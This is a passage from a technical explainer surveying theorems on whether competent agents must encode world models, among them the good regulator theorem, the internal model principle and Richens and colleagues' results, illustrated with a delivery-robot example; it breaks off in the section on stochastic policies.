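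The floor plan has the opposite strengths. It shows that the east door of the mail room leads to the corridor, but it doesn't change when the robot moves or somebody locks a door. It also can't be used to answer queries without a reader. A robot that marks locked doors on the plan, tracks its own position and traces possible routes would satisfy all four definitions.

The lookup table is harder to classify. The robot's current row depends on everything it has observed, so an outsider with a floor plan could often use it to work out where the robot is. But the row contains only one move, with no information about where that move or any other would lead. Still, Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from the choice of moves alone for some policies that serve many goals.

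### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that engineers who build a regulator must build a model, and that a brain must form one to regulate successfully and efficiently. Researchers have cited their theorem more than 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

In the theorem's setting, something happens in the system, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Call the event $s$, the response $r$ and the outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, $s$ includes the bird's flight and $r$ is what happens in the hunter's brain. The events have fixed probabilities, and the regulator is a rule $p(r \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it optimal if it makes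 the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. Suppose these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the regulator shifts 0.1 of probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one, the entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the original rule wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each event. If several responses produce that outcome, the regulator can use one and drop the rest, which leaves a function $h$ from events to responses.

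Conant and Ashby say that the regulator is a model of the system in the sense that its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping" $h$. However, $h$ can be constant. Suppose a delivery robot drops every parcel down the same lift shaft, wherever the parcel came from. The outcome never varies, so the entropy is zero and the policy is optimal. The robot therefore counts as a model of the system, although $I(R;S) = 0$ and so its responses fail even the weakest of the four definitions. Measuring success by expected utility would rule out this policy, but a constant response would still be optimal whenever one action is best in every state.

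Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. One of his complaints is that the rule $p(r \mid s)$ lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly. A regulator that copies its input to its output would then qualify as a model of the system, however complex the system was. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that regulators that are not models could be equally successful, and called them "unnecessarily complex".

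### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first replaces perfect observation of the state $S$ with an observation $X$ that may leave $S$ uncertain, and replaces entropy with expected utility as the objective. The best response then depends on $X$ only through the posterior distribution $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the possible states after the observation. Two observations with the same posterior lead to the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds identically to both. It is therefore equivalent to a regulator that calculates the posterior and then acts on it, although it need not calculate the posterior itself.

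The more important change is to make the regulator store information before it learns what the information is for. It sees $X$, keeps a memory $M$ and loses access to $X$. Then a second input, $Y$, determines which task it faces, and it must choose a response from $M$ and $Y$. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one task has different best responses. Under that condition, a regulator that performs optimally and stores as little as possible must satisfy

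$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

The memory is therefore the posterior distribution in some code.

For an example with two hidden states, suppose the lift in the robot's building is either working or broken. In the morning the robot passes a panel with a red, amber or green light, which indicates how likely the lift is to work. Later, when it can no longer see the panel, it receives a parcel for either the top floor or a middle floor. Taking the lift scores 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the stairs always scores 5 for the top floor and 7.5 for the middle floor.

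| Light | Chance that the lift works | Expected score for the lift | Best choice, top floor | Best choice, middle floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 2 | Stairs | Stairs |
| Amber | 0.6 | 6 | Lift | Stairs |
| Green | 0.9 | 9 | Lift | Lift |

If every parcel went to the top floor, the robot could treat amber and green alike. When both tasks are possible, each light requires a different pair of choices, so the robot must remember which of the three lights it saw. If the lights are equally common, this raises the minimum memory from 0.92 bits to 1.58 bits.

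Whether the tasks are varied enough depends on which posteriors can occur. Suppose the panel also had a blue light that meant a 0.95 chance of a working lift. Blue and green would lead to the same choices on both tasks, so the smallest memory would merge them and lose information about the posterior. A third task in which the stairs scored 9.2 would separate them. The robot would need infinitely many tasks to distinguish every possible probability by choices between lift and stairs.

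Even without the requirement to store as little as possible, the robot would have to distinguish every posterior, though it could also remember the colour of the carpet. Optimality matters more than that requirement. A robot that treats amber as green makes a worse choice only when it has seen amber and receives a parcel for the middle floor. If the lights and the tasks are all equally likely, its average score falls from 7.33 to 7.08. Nearly optimal performance is therefore compatible with a memory that has lost part of the posterior. One commenter on Wentworth's post inferred that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because trained networks are rarely exactly optimal.

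Wentworth's later rule against behavioural equivalence, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, also applies to the repaired theorem, even though $M$ is a part inside the regulator. The theorem assumes that this part exists and establishes only which observations it must distinguish, which can be determined from behaviour alone. Amber and green need different memories because some later task leads to different choices, and the same test separates the states of a minimal automaton. A table with three labels and six stored choices would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything.

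Wentworth regarded the repair as a side project in a search for conditions under which a model matches the system's structure as well as its black-box function. He calls the limit on memory "somewhat-artificial" in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), because the theorem imposes it directly instead of deriving it from a selection process.

### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

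In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), Touchette and Lloyd showed that a controller that gathers n bits of information about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most n bits more than is possible without observation. The good regulator theorem doesn't specify how much information a regulator needs. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains Touchette and Lloyd's result for people working on the agent structure problem, and distinguishes "blind" policies, which act without observing, from "sighted" ones.

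Let $X$ be the state before the action, $X'$ the state after it, and $C$ the state of the controller, which determines the action. If $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$ is the reduction in entropy, then

$$\Delta H_{\text{sighted}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of 16 rooms, so its location has 4 bits of entropy. If each available action only rearranges the rooms' contents, a blind policy can't reduce the entropy. A robot that always gets the parcel to the mail room must have 4 bits of information about where the parcel started. But if the robot can tilt the whole floor so that everything slides into the mail room, a blind policy removes all 4 bits and the robot needs no information. The bound thus allows for the constant policies that pose a problem for the good regulator theorem.

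Given the controller's state, the uncertainty about $X$ averages $H(X) - I(X;C)$. The action is fixed within each controller state, as it is under a blind policy, so it can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ of this uncertainty. Not knowing the controller's state cannot reduce the uncertainty about $X'$, so the bound follows.

The maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and a robot can take one of two actions. The first moves the parcel to room 1 if it is in room 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The second moves it from room 3 or 4 to room 1, from room 1 to room 3, and from room 2 to room 4. If the robot acts blindly, either action removes only half a bit of entropy. If it has one bit of information, telling it whether the parcel is in the first two rooms or the last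 two, it can always get the parcel to room 1, which removes 2 bits. The bound still holds, because the first action removes a full bit when the parcel is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2.

The bound covers a single action whose effects have fixed probabilities, and like the good regulator theorem, it measures success by entropy. It holds for any controller mechanism but guarantees only statistical dependence. The robot's 4 bits can be a room number, with no information about how rooms connect or what the robot's motors do.

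### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a result in control theory, does concern how the environment changes. Francis and Wonham published it in 1976, originally for linear systems. Roughly, it says that a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of the process that generates them. Suppose a moving floor pushes the robot sideways with a force that rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When the robot is exactly on course, its error signal is zero, but its motors must still push back in time with the floor. The rhythm can't come from the error signal, so the controller has to generate it.

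Wonham's more abstract version drops the linear equations. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains it with a joint state $x$ of the controller and its environment, which changes at each step to $\alpha(x)$. The controller's part of that state is $\gamma(x)$. The joint state stays within a set of good states, and there are two further conditions:

- Within the good set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
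- Two different joint states never produce the same sequence of controller states forever.

Each controller state therefore corresponds to exactly one joint state in the region where the system remains. If two joint states shared a controller state, the first condition would give them the same sequence of controller states from then on, and the second would make them the same joint state. The controller also follows its own rule $\beta$, with $\gamma(\alpha(x)) = \beta(\gamma(x))$, so anyone who knows the correspondence can follow the environment by watching the controller.

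A commenter objected that this sounds like assuming the conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, and replied that the substantive claim is that real controllers meet these conditions. That claim is doubtful because, as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, a controller has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error, which violates the first condition. Their reconstruction also assumes that the controller sees the full state of the plant (the thing it controls), and that the combined system eventually reaches the target states from any starting point and stays there. These assumptions give a model of the whole system, including the controller. To get a model of the environment alone, the standard theorem also assumes that each environment state occurs with only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri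 and colleagues find hard to motivate.

The internal model principle yields a model of dynamics, which neither the good regulator theorem nor the Touchette-Lloyd bound does, but that model need not capture the effects of actions. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, Harwood considers two accurate clocks in different towns. Each clock's state determines the other's, so each is a model of the other, yet hitting one with a hammer doesn't affect the other. The correspondence also covers only good states, but a robot that has gone off course needs information about bad ones.

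Harwood also retells an example from Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A radioactive rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate hourly. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, and a low one drags it to the seabed for good. The rock's radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. This and the rock's position together determine whether the present wave is high or low, so the rock meets the conditions and counts as a model of the waves. Thobani concludes that the principle and the good regulator theorem provide no evidence that agents need internal models, because both define "model" so loosely. Thobani holds that a real model makes predictions the agent can use, whereas the rock's state is useful for prediction only to somebody who already knows the pattern of the waves.

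### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions and change what it means to have a model. Each of the agent's internal states has a fixed action, and the agent changes state when it receives a sensor reading. Agent and environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and the agent need not see the whole environment. An observer chooses a set $G$ of good joint states. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the joint system never leaves once it is there.

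The theorem turns $R$ into beliefs. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that the agent is a good regulator with the set $R$ exactly when these beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. To update consistently, a belief must keep every environment state that remains possible after the action and the sensor reading. It may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting.

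Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25°C. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater on, the system cycles through four joint states, which form $R$: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. The state "on" therefore corresponds to the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" to the belief that it is at 21 or 22. Someone with the first belief would expect 21 or 22 after a step of heating. If the sensor then shows 22, the thermostat switches the heater off, and the new belief includes 22, as it should.

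The theorem covers every good regulator in its setting, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it is always the whole set $R$, whatever it observes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. They say much remains to be worked out about what separates the two cases. It also isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to random environments.

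The beliefs come from the observer's choices of system, goal and $R$, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and they don't conclude that an engineer should start by building a model. The patterns that make the interpretation possible are real features of how the thermostat and room interact. But the observer works out that a heated room at 20 or 21 degrees will next be at 21 or 22, while the thermostat only switches the heater on and off.

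## Deriving a world model from competence at many goals

In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an observer decides which states are good and attributes beliefs to the thermostat on that basis. Richens and colleagues leave the observer much less to decide. They prove that if a policy is competent enough at a wide range of goals, anyone can estimate the probabilities that govern its environment by offering it choices between goals and noting its first move. The procedure is the same for every environment, so any information it yields about a particular one must come from the policy.

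### Environments, goals and failure rates

As in Cross's theorem, the environment is a controlled Markov process, with no built-in reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The policy always has access to the current state. It is also deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Composite goals can combine these into a sequence of sub-goals that the policy must achieve in order. The depth $n$ of a sequence is its number of sub-goals. For example, "Reach the corridor eventually, then be in the mail room at the next step" has a depth of 2. The delivery robot gets only one attempt, because the second sub-goal applies to the step after it first reaches the corridor. Composite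 goals can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer. The depth of a composite goal is that of its longest sequence.

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi$ has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta) \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

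If the best possible policy would succeed with probability 0.8, a policy with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed with probability at least 0.72. A policy with a failure rate of zero can still fail most of the time if the goal is so hard that every policy does.

Let $P$ be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Theorem 1 is that if $n > 1$, such a policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every such probability, with

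$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The premise concerns only performance. It includes nothing about the policy's training, its architecture or the consistency of its preferences.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the door to the mail room sticks, so that a push gets the robot from the corridor into the mail room with probability 0.3. A tester who wants to find this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. In both, the robot must push the door ten times, going back to the corridor after each push. The first requires at most $k$ of the pushes to succeed, and the second requires more than $k$. They also require different first actions, so the robot's first action commits it to one alternative and the tester needn't watch the rest of the run.

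The robot can always get back to the corridor eventually, and there is no time limit. Its chance of success therefore depends only on how many of the ten pushes are likely to work:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than $k$ |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than $k$ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than $k$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most $k$ |
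| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most $k$ |

As the tester raises $k$, an optimal robot switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at $k = 3$, which is the median number of successes. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is exact only by luck, since an optimal robot would switch at 3 for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36.

A robot with a positive failure rate $\delta$ may pick the worse alternative when the two are about equally likely. At $k = 2$, "at most $k$" is only 62 per cent as likely as the other alternative, so a robot can switch there only if $\delta$ is at least 0.38. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must still switch at $k = 3$.

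The general proof follows the same steps. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $N$ trials, let $P$ be the probability of success in each, and let $k^*$ be the lowest $k$ at which the policy chooses "at most $k$". The failure rate permits that choice only if $P(X \le k^*) \ge (1-\delta)P(X > k^*)$. It permits the opposite choice at $k^* - 1$ only if $P(X \ge k^*) \ge (1-\delta)P(X < k^*)$. Rearranging these gives

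$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

When $\delta = 0$ both lower limits are one half, which defines a median. Otherwise $k^*$ can be some way from the median, but not far out in either tail. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that $X$ is at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. If $k^*$ is $t$ standard deviations from the mean, then $t^2$ can be at most $1/(1-\delta)$, so

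$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the error of the estimate $k^*/N$. Each trial has two sub-goals, making the push and getting the required result. The opening move adds one more, so $N$ trials have a depth of $n = 2N + 1$. Substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the bound in Theorem 1.

Ten trials have a depth of 21. With $n = 101$, which means 50 trials, and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for the sticking door is

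$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{100 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.07,$$

so the estimate must be between about 0.23 and 0.37. A guarantee of 0.01 would require a depth of nearly 4,700. Depth can also make up for incompetence. A policy that has only 1 per cent of the best possible chance of success gives the same bound of 0.07 if it keeps up that standard to a depth of 9,001.

The tester can repeat the procedure for every starting state, action and result. With 50 trials, $k$ has 51 possible values, but repeatedly halving the range finds a switch in about six questions. The estimate is exact for transitions that are certain or impossible, because the error bound is zero when $P$ is 0 or 1. However, the procedure can miss rare transitions. If a lift breaks down on one journey in 1,000, "no breakdowns" is the better bet for up to 692 journeys, so an optimal policy makes the same choices on shorter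 goals as it would if the lift never broke down.

### Goals one step ahead

The bound is useless at $n = 1$, so it does not settle whether a policy that pursues only immediate results must also encode the dynamics. Theorem 2 shows that it need not. If a policy is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, even when all of the policy's choices are known.

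The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Suppose the robot gets from the corridor to the mail room with probability $q$ whatever it does. Every action is then equally good for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal. This holds for every $q$, so one cannot infer $q$ from the robot's choices.

*How much information does an optimal policy contain about…*, an informal explainer from Dovetail, points out that environments in which all actions have the same outcome take up zero volume in the space of possible environments. But the argument doesn't depend on exact ties. Suppose that door A leads to the mail room with probability 0.9 and door B with probability 0.3, so the robot chooses A. In a second building, the dynamics are a mixture of 1 per cent these dynamics and 99 per cent dynamics in which both doors lead there with probability 0.5. The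 chances become 0.504 and 0.498. The ranking of the doors is unchanged for every set of destinations, because the shared part adds the same amount to both. The robot therefore makes the same one-step choices in both buildings, although A's chance of leading to the mail room is almost halved in the second.

The choice of A rules out every building in which B is more likely to lead to the mail room, though it leaves each door's probability unconstrained when taken alone. Richens and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that no procedure can even partly determine the transition probabilities from a policy of this kind. The deeper goals of Theorem 1 avoid this limitation by making the policy compare an action's successes with the same action's failures. Even a single trial, at depth 3, reveals whether an optimal policy's chance of success is above or below one half.

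### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on random walks of eleven different lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, using ten agents for each length and a different walk for each agent.

They used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof, with weaker guarantees. It offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the sticking door, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two successes in a row and 0.027 for three. An optimal policy therefore switches from successes to failures when the tester asks for three successes. Placing the switch halfway between two and three and solving $P^{2.5} = (1-P)^{10}$ gives an estimate of 0.28 for the probability of success.

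Every agent failed completely at some achievable goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the dynamics fairly accurately. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 when the maximum goal depth was raised from 10 to 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, so querying a poorly trained agent about longer goals helps very little.

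Across agents with different amounts of training, the error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in the theorem. But $n$ here is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* shortfall from the best possible policy was still about 4 per cent, so it measures the agent's capability.

These results show that low average regret can be enough to recover a world model in practice, even when worst-case regret is very high. They are weaker evidence that competent agents in general contain world models, because these agents had one by design. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and then chose whatever its estimates favoured. The procedure recovered a model from these choices alone. At the greatest depth, its errors shrank by a factor of 5 when the walks became 20 times longer. This is close to the factor of about 4.5 expected from sampling error, which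 normally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' own estimates.

Richens and colleagues describe a version of the theorem for this situation. If a policy is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same bound, whether or not the model is right. This version has to assume that the policy has a model. The original theorem assumes success in the real environment and recovers its dynamics, which distinguishes it from results like Savage's theorem, where an observer attributes beliefs that may be false.

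### How much the premise assumes

The most common complaint is about the goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, accept them as an assumption but say that the class "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The sticking door example supports this. The alternative "at most two successes in ten pushes" covers 56 possible orders of success and failure, and the other alternative covers the remaining 968. The robot's first move is in effect its answer to a question about the door, and the rest of the run adds little to that answer.

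The premise isn't circular, because it mentions only performance. But it makes the theorem less surprising than the phrase "a wide range of goals" suggests. Richens and colleagues do point out that the proof needs only a small family of composite goals, about $n$ of them, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. How much the theorem implies about an agent that is good at everyday tasks depends on whether those tasks require equally fine comparisons. One task is not enough. Harwood and colleagues' formula, which assumes that all environments are equally likely beforehand, implies that a policy that is optimal for a single reward function in a world with 20 states and 5 actions carries about 46 bits of information about that world, whereas describing the world completely takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

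In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption of a uniform failure rate. They prove that, for any $\delta$ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy with no memory does worse than $\delta$ allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, a robot that has 99 per cent of the best possible chance of getting through each of 69 doors in a row has less than half the best possible chance of getting through them all.

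This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which holds for whatever depth a policy can manage. The theorem implies that any failure rate below 1 gives an arbitrarily accurate model if $n$ is large enough, but this is less interesting given that few real agents will keep the same failure rate as goals become deeper. Some could in principle, because the result of Lu and colleagues doesn't cover policies with memory. For example, a policy that makes a slightly inferior first move and then plays perfectly has the same failure rate at every depth, but it has to remember that it has already moved.

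Lu and colleagues also object that, with a uniform failure rate, poor performance in one place can remove the guarantee everywhere else. A robot might handle every door in a building well except one in a disused basement. If it fails completely at some goals involving that door, its uniform failure rate is 1 and the bound gives no information about any door. They propose certifying transitions one at a time. This is a sensible way to use the result, and the original proof already allows it, since the estimate for each door relies only on goals about that door.

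Their third complaint, that the bound is loose at moderate depths, is plainly right. For the sticking door with 50 trials and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound allows a switch anywhere from $k = 12$ to $k = 18$, while the binomial probabilities allow only $k = 15$, which gives exactly 0.3. The bound is loose because it uses the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution and so doesn't account for the binomial's thin tails. Richens and colleagues also derive a better rate for small $\delta$ and large $n$, with an error on the order of $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

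The theorem's assumptions about the environment limit its contribution to the agent-like structure conjecture more seriously. It assumes that the policy sees the whole state, and Wentworth's tests exclude such frameworks. It also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as falling down a stairwell or breaking the parcel. The policy must be deterministic because the proof treats each first move as a definite answer, and a policy that chose at random could give both answers. Later theorems drop some of these assumptions. Examples are those in Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and those of Nayebi, who works with average regret.

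The goals must also be supplied from outside and specified in terms of the environment's actual states. A policy with one built-in aim cannot be given these choices, however well it pursues that aim, yet the conjecture is meant to cover such systems too.

### Whether the policy uses what it encodes

Theorem 1 shows that the dynamics can be recovered from the policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the system uses them in any particular way, such as for planning. The theorem also does not locate the dynamics anywhere inside the system.

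Two robots that pass the same tests illustrate the difference. The first stores the number 0.3 for the sticking door. For a goal about $N$ pushes, it calculates the binomial probabilities and picks the better alternative. The second stores the list 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, which gives the right place to switch for each number of pushes from one to ten. It looks up the entry for $N$ and compares it with $k$. The robots make the same choices on all of these goals, so a tester gets the same estimates from both. Only the first calculates how likely a push is to do anything. The second has the same information in a form it can't use for anything else, such as deciding whether to go round by another door.

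The same is true of any two policies with the same behaviour, because the recovery procedure takes only behaviour as its input. Under Wentworth's rule that behavioural equivalence does not count, Theorem 1 is therefore not a theorem about structure. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* takes its type of environment from Theorem 1 and reaches a conclusion about mechanism, but not about the dynamics, and no result yet covers both.

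The test goals don't even require the robot to find its way around. Cifuentes observes that a policy can achieve these goals with the best possible probability while moving mostly at random, with all the "reasoning" in the first step. In a finite building where every room is reachable from every other, a robot that wanders at random will eventually get back to the corridor, and the goals don't penalise it for being slow. Cifuentes suggests that a time penalty might change this, though it might also make the theorem about partly hidden environments false.

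Limiting the policy's size could make a policy that encodes the dynamics more likely to use them. The second robot's list works for only one kind of goal, while the premise of Theorem 1 covers every composite goal up to depth $n$. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$. Even with only two alternatives per goal and a depth of at most 2, a world with 20 states and 5 actions has around $10^{120}$ of them, so no physical robot could store a separate response to each. A robot that did well at all of them would have to compute its responses, and an obvious way to do that is to predict what its actions will lead to. There may be other ways, but the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't help determine whether there are, because it uses a small family of goals and lets the policy be any size.

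For the same reason, the theorem supports weaker conclusions about training methods than Richens and colleagues suggest under the heading "No model-free path to general agents". Model-free methods train a policy without building a separate predictor of the environment. The theorem implies that if they succeed at enough goals, the trained policy will encode the dynamics anyway, but not that they will fail. Richens and colleagues conclude that this removes a key motivation for such methods, since learning the dynamics is unavoidable. That is a fair point against anyone who hoped to avoid the learning problem, but an engineer might still prefer a policy that responds quickly without running a simulation first. The paper's title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easy to misread, because the theorem shows that a general agent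 needs a policy from which someone else could build a model.

A robot might also have an accurate map but a bad planner, and so fail at goals that its map would have allowed it to achieve. The recovery procedure would then return estimates that are poor or have no guarantee of accuracy. Richens and colleagues accept that examining a network's internal activity might reveal a model that their method misses.

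## World-model theorems with weaker or different assumptions

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that a policy observes the whole state, never acts at random and keeps the same failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Later results drop one or more of these assumptions, and an earlier theorem reaches a stronger conclusion by changing the environment instead of the goal. All of them concern information that an observer could extract from behaviour, so none shows where or in what form a policy stores it.

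### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The model is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. The network also gives the effects of interventions, such as fixing one variable at a chosen value.

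Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a lift and the stairs. The lift scores 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the stairs always score 5. The building is on mains power 60 per cent of the time and on a backup generator otherwise. The lift works with probability 0.8 on mains power and 0.3 on the generator.

The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping "on" and "off". Richens and Everitt restrict the changes because an intervention that made the lift depend on the power supply would require assuming that the power supply isn't an effect of the lift. The agent may receive a description of the change. This only makes low regret easier to achieve,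 so the theorem also covers agents that achieve it without a description.

The proof finds the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. A tester puts the building on mains power, disables the lift with probability $1-q$, and tells the robot $q$. The lift is then worth $8q$ on average, so an optimal robot takes it when $q$ is above 0.625 and uses the stairs when $q$ is below that. The tester knows the scores but not the lift's reliability. If the lift works with probability $p$ on mains power, the robot should switch when $10pq = 5$, so the tester can infer from a switch at $q = 0.625$ that $p = 0.8$.

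On the generator, an optimal robot uses the stairs, so the tester mixes in a lift that is certain to work. The robot then switches at $q = 5/7$, which gives 0.3. The power supply therefore affects the lift. Once the tester has both figures, they can work out how often the building is on mains power from the robot's choices when nobody touches the power supply. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the general argument as an induction that starts with the direct causes of the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on. It recovers every variable that influences the utility, even ones the agent never observes.

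For agents that aren't optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. If the robot can lose up to half a point on average, it may switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the estimate of 0.8 could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. The recovered model can then miss weak causal links. For example, if the lift worked with probability 0.8 on mains power and 0.75 on the generator, the tester could not tell whether the power supply mattered.

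### Why this requires more than handling many goals

Consider a second building in which the influence runs the other way. The lift works 60 per cent of the time whatever the power supply, but a broken lift often trips the mains. The building is on mains power with probability 0.8 when the lift works and 0.3 when it is broken. Both buildings have the same joint probabilities:

| | Lift works | Lift broken |
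|---|---|---|
| Mains power | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Generator | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The robot's choice affects neither variable, so its average score depends only on this table. The best choice is the same in both buildings, whatever scores a tester assigns to the lift and the stairs. A robot could therefore be optimal for every task of this kind without any information about which variable causes which.

If an electrician switches the power to the generator by hand, the lift works with probability 0.3 in the first building and 0.6 in the second, so the robot should use the stairs in the first and the lift in the second. Only a robot that copes with such changes has to distinguish the two buildings. Richens and Everitt also show that success at one task under all the changes determines the optimal policy for every other utility function on the same variables.

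The 2025 theorem leaves a similar gap, even though its policies act on the environment. Nayebi points out that transition probabilities do not, in general, identify causal relations between parts of the same state.

The stronger conclusion requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, the tester must know the utility function, and there must be no single policy that is best whatever the probabilities are. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions together have zero volume in the space of possible environments. Each exception requires an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how much the lift's arrival time varies but doesn't change the average score of any decision.

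For the agent-like structure conjecture, the most serious restriction is that the decision can't affect any environment variable that matters to the utility. For example, taking the lift must not change whether the lift works. The restriction allows classification and forecasting but excludes steering the world through a series of actions, which is what the conjecture is about. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove the restriction, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does so. Its result covers agents whose actions affect their environment, and the paper applies it to sequential tasks with hidden states. The paper also identifies conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

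Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which is more accurate than saying that the agent has learned one. As with the 2025 theorem, a robot that stored only its switching points would pass the same tests.

### Random policies

Cifuentes keeps the goals of the 2025 theorem but allows the policy to be stochastic. The tester offers the robot the same choice between "at most $k$ successful pushes" and "more than $k$", but records the probability of each first move. In practice, this means asking the same question many times.

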